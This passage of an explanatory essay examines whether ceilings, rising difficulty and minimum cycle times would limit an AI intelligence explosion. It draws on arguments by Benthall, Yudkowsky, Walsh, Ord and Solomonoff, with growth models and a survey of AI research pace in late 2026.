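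A need for outside input can limit speed in another way. Suppose each improvement takes 20 days of thinking and 10 days of experiment. However fast the AI thinks, each improvement still takes at least 10 days, so the pace can at most triple. Under Alexander's theorem, designers might have to wait for a partner or for new information, but they could make the number of generations before that wait as large as they liked.

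A self-model's size matters for takeoff only if the self-model grows faster than the whole system. A self-model that always takes up a tenth of the system slows growth slightly. If its share kept rising as the system grew, growth could become slower than exponential.

### How soon a ceiling would bind

Suppose that ability doubles every year. A ceiling at 10 times the present level would end takeoff in just over three years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), while a ceiling at a million times the present level would allow about 20 years of doubling (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9).

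Real growth would probably slow before it reached the ceiling. In the logistic model, which biologists use for populations that run short of space, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room that remains. With a ceiling at 10 times the present ability, reaching 9 times takes 6.3 years, twice as long as without a ceiling. With a ceiling at a million times, reaching the same point takes only about six minutes longer than without one. Nobody could detect a ceiling that high by watching the early stages of takeoff.

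None of the theorems establishes how high the limit is. Mahoney's logarithmic bound is measured in bits of complexity, which are a poor guide to ability, and Alexander's theorem sets no maximum length for a chain of successors. Yampolskiy, who lists most of these obstacles in his survey, concludes that any upper bounds are probably very far away. A process that eventually stopped at such a bound would still seem, by today's standards, to produce superintelligence.

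Yampolskiy also conjectures that if intelligence has a maximum, all self-improving systems will end up with the same design. They would reach the maximum by different routes, then shorten their code to run faster, until each arrived at the smallest program with that level of ability. The conjecture fails if several equally short programs reach the maximum. It also assumes that every system gets that far, and many might not.

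In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord lists lower ceilings where growth might stop first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of that chip. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly things that people know but cannot put into words. A system may also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Only one item on the list resembles a self-referential limit, namely that even an ideal reasoner may be unable to predict other agents.

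### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall argues that an intelligence explosion requires an AI to get much better at prediction by modifying itself, and that it can't. He treats the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its starting probabilities (its prior) as data arrive. Such a reasoner could improve in four respects:

- **Accuracy.** It could carry out the update more exactly, but no update is better than a perfect one.
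- **Speed.** It could compute the update faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start with better probabilities. But the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- **Data.** It could collect more informative data. Benthall knows of no bound here, but the agent has to interact with the world to get them, and how hard that is depends on the world.

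He concludes that better algorithms alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

The bounds on accuracy and speed are real, but we can infer little from them about the range near human ability. A program that runs a million times slower than its hardware allows can double its speed about 20 times before it reaches the bound. To rule out an explosion, Benthall would have to show that present systems are already close to perfect inference, and he does not try to. The bound on the prior matters less than it seems, because a designer can start its successor with everything it has learned. Benthall's own analysis also leaves open the possibility that a system could improve by acquiring more data or hardware.

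Benthall's stronger point is that recalcitrance need not stay constant, because a system may make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the system's growing effort, and intelligence increases by a roughly fixed amount each year. Benthall accepts that this does not decisively refute an explosion. The argument is based on the time and resources needed for search, hardware and data, and would apply equally to engineers improving somebody else's machine.

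### Returns on reinvestment

The effect of rising difficulty on takeoff depends on how much ability has to grow. In every case in the table below, the first doubling of ability takes a year, but the cases differ in how the yearly gain changes as ability grows.

| Ability gained per year | Time to reach 10 times the start | Time to reach a million times the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9 years | About a million years |
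| Grows with the square root of ability | 5.2 years | About 2,400 years |
| Grows in proportion to ability | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| Grows with the square of ability | 1.8 years | About a minute short of 2 years |

If improvement gets harder as ability rises, that could therefore matter far more than a distant ceiling. With a constant yearly gain, a ceiling at a million would make practically no difference. But the early stages look fairly similar in all four cases, so a few years of data may not show which one applies.

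In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes three cases by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, the first of which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Most problems involve searching a space that grows exponentially, so an effort of w might return a gain of only log(w). A million units of effort would then return about 14 units (using natural logarithms). If the AI reinvested those and repeated the effort with 1,000,014 units, its gain would rise by only 0.000014. In this case, millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would accomplish little more than one.

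The second case is "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. Each AI contributes only a small part of the progress, as each researcher does now. The third is an "explosion", in which an AI's growth is much steeper than that of human civilisation. Yudkowsky expects this because an AI could make changes to itself equivalent to enlarging a brain or speeding up its neurons, which people have never been able to do with the proceeds of agriculture or science.

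The historical evidence is mixed. Exponentially more computing power makes a given chess program only linearly stronger, as the fizzle would predict. But better algorithms let a later program, Deep Rybka 3, outrate Deep Blue by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Human evolution also did not need exponentially more time for each advance, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it. Yudkowsky infers that no single law covers all these processes and that researchers should model the returns on each kind of investment separately. He treats the size of the returns as the open question, and refers readers elsewhere for replies to the claim that Gödel's theorem forbids an intelligence explosion.

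In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks that arguments for an intelligence explosion confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. When he wrote, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

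This is a good objection to the assumption that the two abilities grow together. If a hundredfold gain in general ability made an AI only ten times better at AI research, growth would follow the second row of the table instead of the third. But it does not show that research ability stays fixed. Speech recognition is of little use for designing AI, but programming is a large part of the work, and AI systems now do much of it at leading laboratories. In the experiments with *Hyperagents*, the procedure for making improvements itself improved somewhat, though this faded over a longer run.

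Walsh gives several other arguments, including diminishing returns, but only one touches on self-reference. He notes that no amount of improvement will make an undecidable problem decidable, and that even exponential progress is not enough to solve some decidable ones. For instance, if solving a puzzle of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 in the same time. These facts restrict what a system can eventually do, but they do not determine how quickly it gets better at the problems it can solve. Walsh expects superhuman AI without runaway improvement, and says that limits on intelligence could be near the human level or far above it.

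### The time each cycle takes

The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each step takes as well as how much it adds. In the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more. According to Yudkowsky, the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

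Ord makes this delay central to the analysis of takeoff. He calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. Many earlier models leave it out and assume that ability, A, grows continuously at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ.

If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, as in the last row of the table above. Nobody expects infinite intelligence, but the equation might describe part of a real takeoff before growth reached some limit.

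Economists have derived a value of r for AI that can do research as well as people can. In their model, A measures how efficiently the AI uses computing power, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and r = 1 + λ − β. The value of λ is at most 1, and it falls as researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. The value of β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β.

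A self-referential limit could affect growth by raising β. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, r would be 1.2, and growth would be explosive. If the difficulty of understanding ever larger systems added 0.4 to β, r would fall to 0.8, and growth would be slower than exponential. But no theorem about self-reference gives a value for that increase, and it could be zero.

The more general equation dA/dt = f(A) also has cases between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. The time A takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. If f(A) = A log A, this integral is infinite, so A is finite at every date, even though it grows faster than any exponential.

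Real improvement comes in steps, and this makes infinite growth much harder to achieve. If every cycle takes at least a day, an AI can complete only finitely many cycles by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles would fit into a finite time.
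2. The gains from those cycles add up to more than any fixed amount.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the n-th cycle takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so A stays finite at every date even if each cycle multiplies it by a huge factor. If the n-th cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and A becomes infinite within it even if the n-th cycle adds only 1/n. The second condition fails if there is a ceiling, and the first fails if each cycle has a minimum time.

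Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed would be infinite.

If no cycle can take less than a day, the AI completes ten doublings in almost exactly four years, which makes it about 1,000 times as fast as at the start. It then doubles once a day, reaching a million times its original speed ten days later. If the minimum is 30 days, it reaches 32 times its original speed in just under four years and needs another 15 months to reach a million. The AI's speed stays finite in both cases, but with a one-day minimum, people living through it would hardly notice the difference from having no minimum at all.

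Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better training methods take months to try and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds a takeoff in four phases plausible:

1. Ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the research, cycles get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
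3. Cycles cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Self-reference might help set the minimum cycle time. Since no general shortcut can predict what every successor will do, a designer may have to run each one to test it, and testing it on a month-long project may take a month. The minimum cycle time would affect the second and third phases, while the height of the ceiling would mainly affect the fourth.

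Takeoff could still be fast even if a limit prevented infinite growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, without any change in the shape of the growth curve.

### The pace of AI research in late 2026

Google DeepMind's own assessments are mixed. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

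The same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company's AI development was accelerating and that researchers and models were building the next version together. *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his remarks alongside a Google safety report, which states that people must still review every code change. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it with the faster pace of new releases (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

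These statements can all be true. "Recursive self-improvement" here means that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors, which it could do without raising the overall rate of progress. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory may need more help from AI just to keep its index rising steadily. The effect may also have grown between October and late November. But the October report is better evidence about the period it covers, because it contains measurements and Kavukcuoglu and Brin gave only general impressions.

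People steer 88 per cent of the code changes, which suggests roughly why a speed-up might be small. If all changes took equal effort and AI made the other 12 per cent instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.14 times as fast. AI probably also speeds up the changes that people steer, so the real gain could be much larger. In the growth model, human review acts as a filter, much like an imperfect automatic test, but Google chooses to impose it.

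Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the same month. Two models above the trend could mark the start of an acceleration or a temporary jump. Ord notes that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so a steady rise in an index is not enough to conclude that progress is slow or constant.

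Some forecasters already see a larger effect. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is too high, or does not apply to other laboratories, the forecast loses much of its support.

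None of these assessments relies on a self-referential limit. DeepMind attributes its results to computing power, investment and the work people still do, Epoch measures performance, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates from an estimated speed-up. A limit on self-modelling or self-verification could contribute to a future slowdown, but so could a shortage of chips or data, or the ordinary causes that may explain plateaus in self-training.

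Ord cautions that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow growth can later speed up and fast growth can later slow down. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. A continued fall in these times would be evidence of the second phase of his model. If they stopped falling, researchers could look for the cause.
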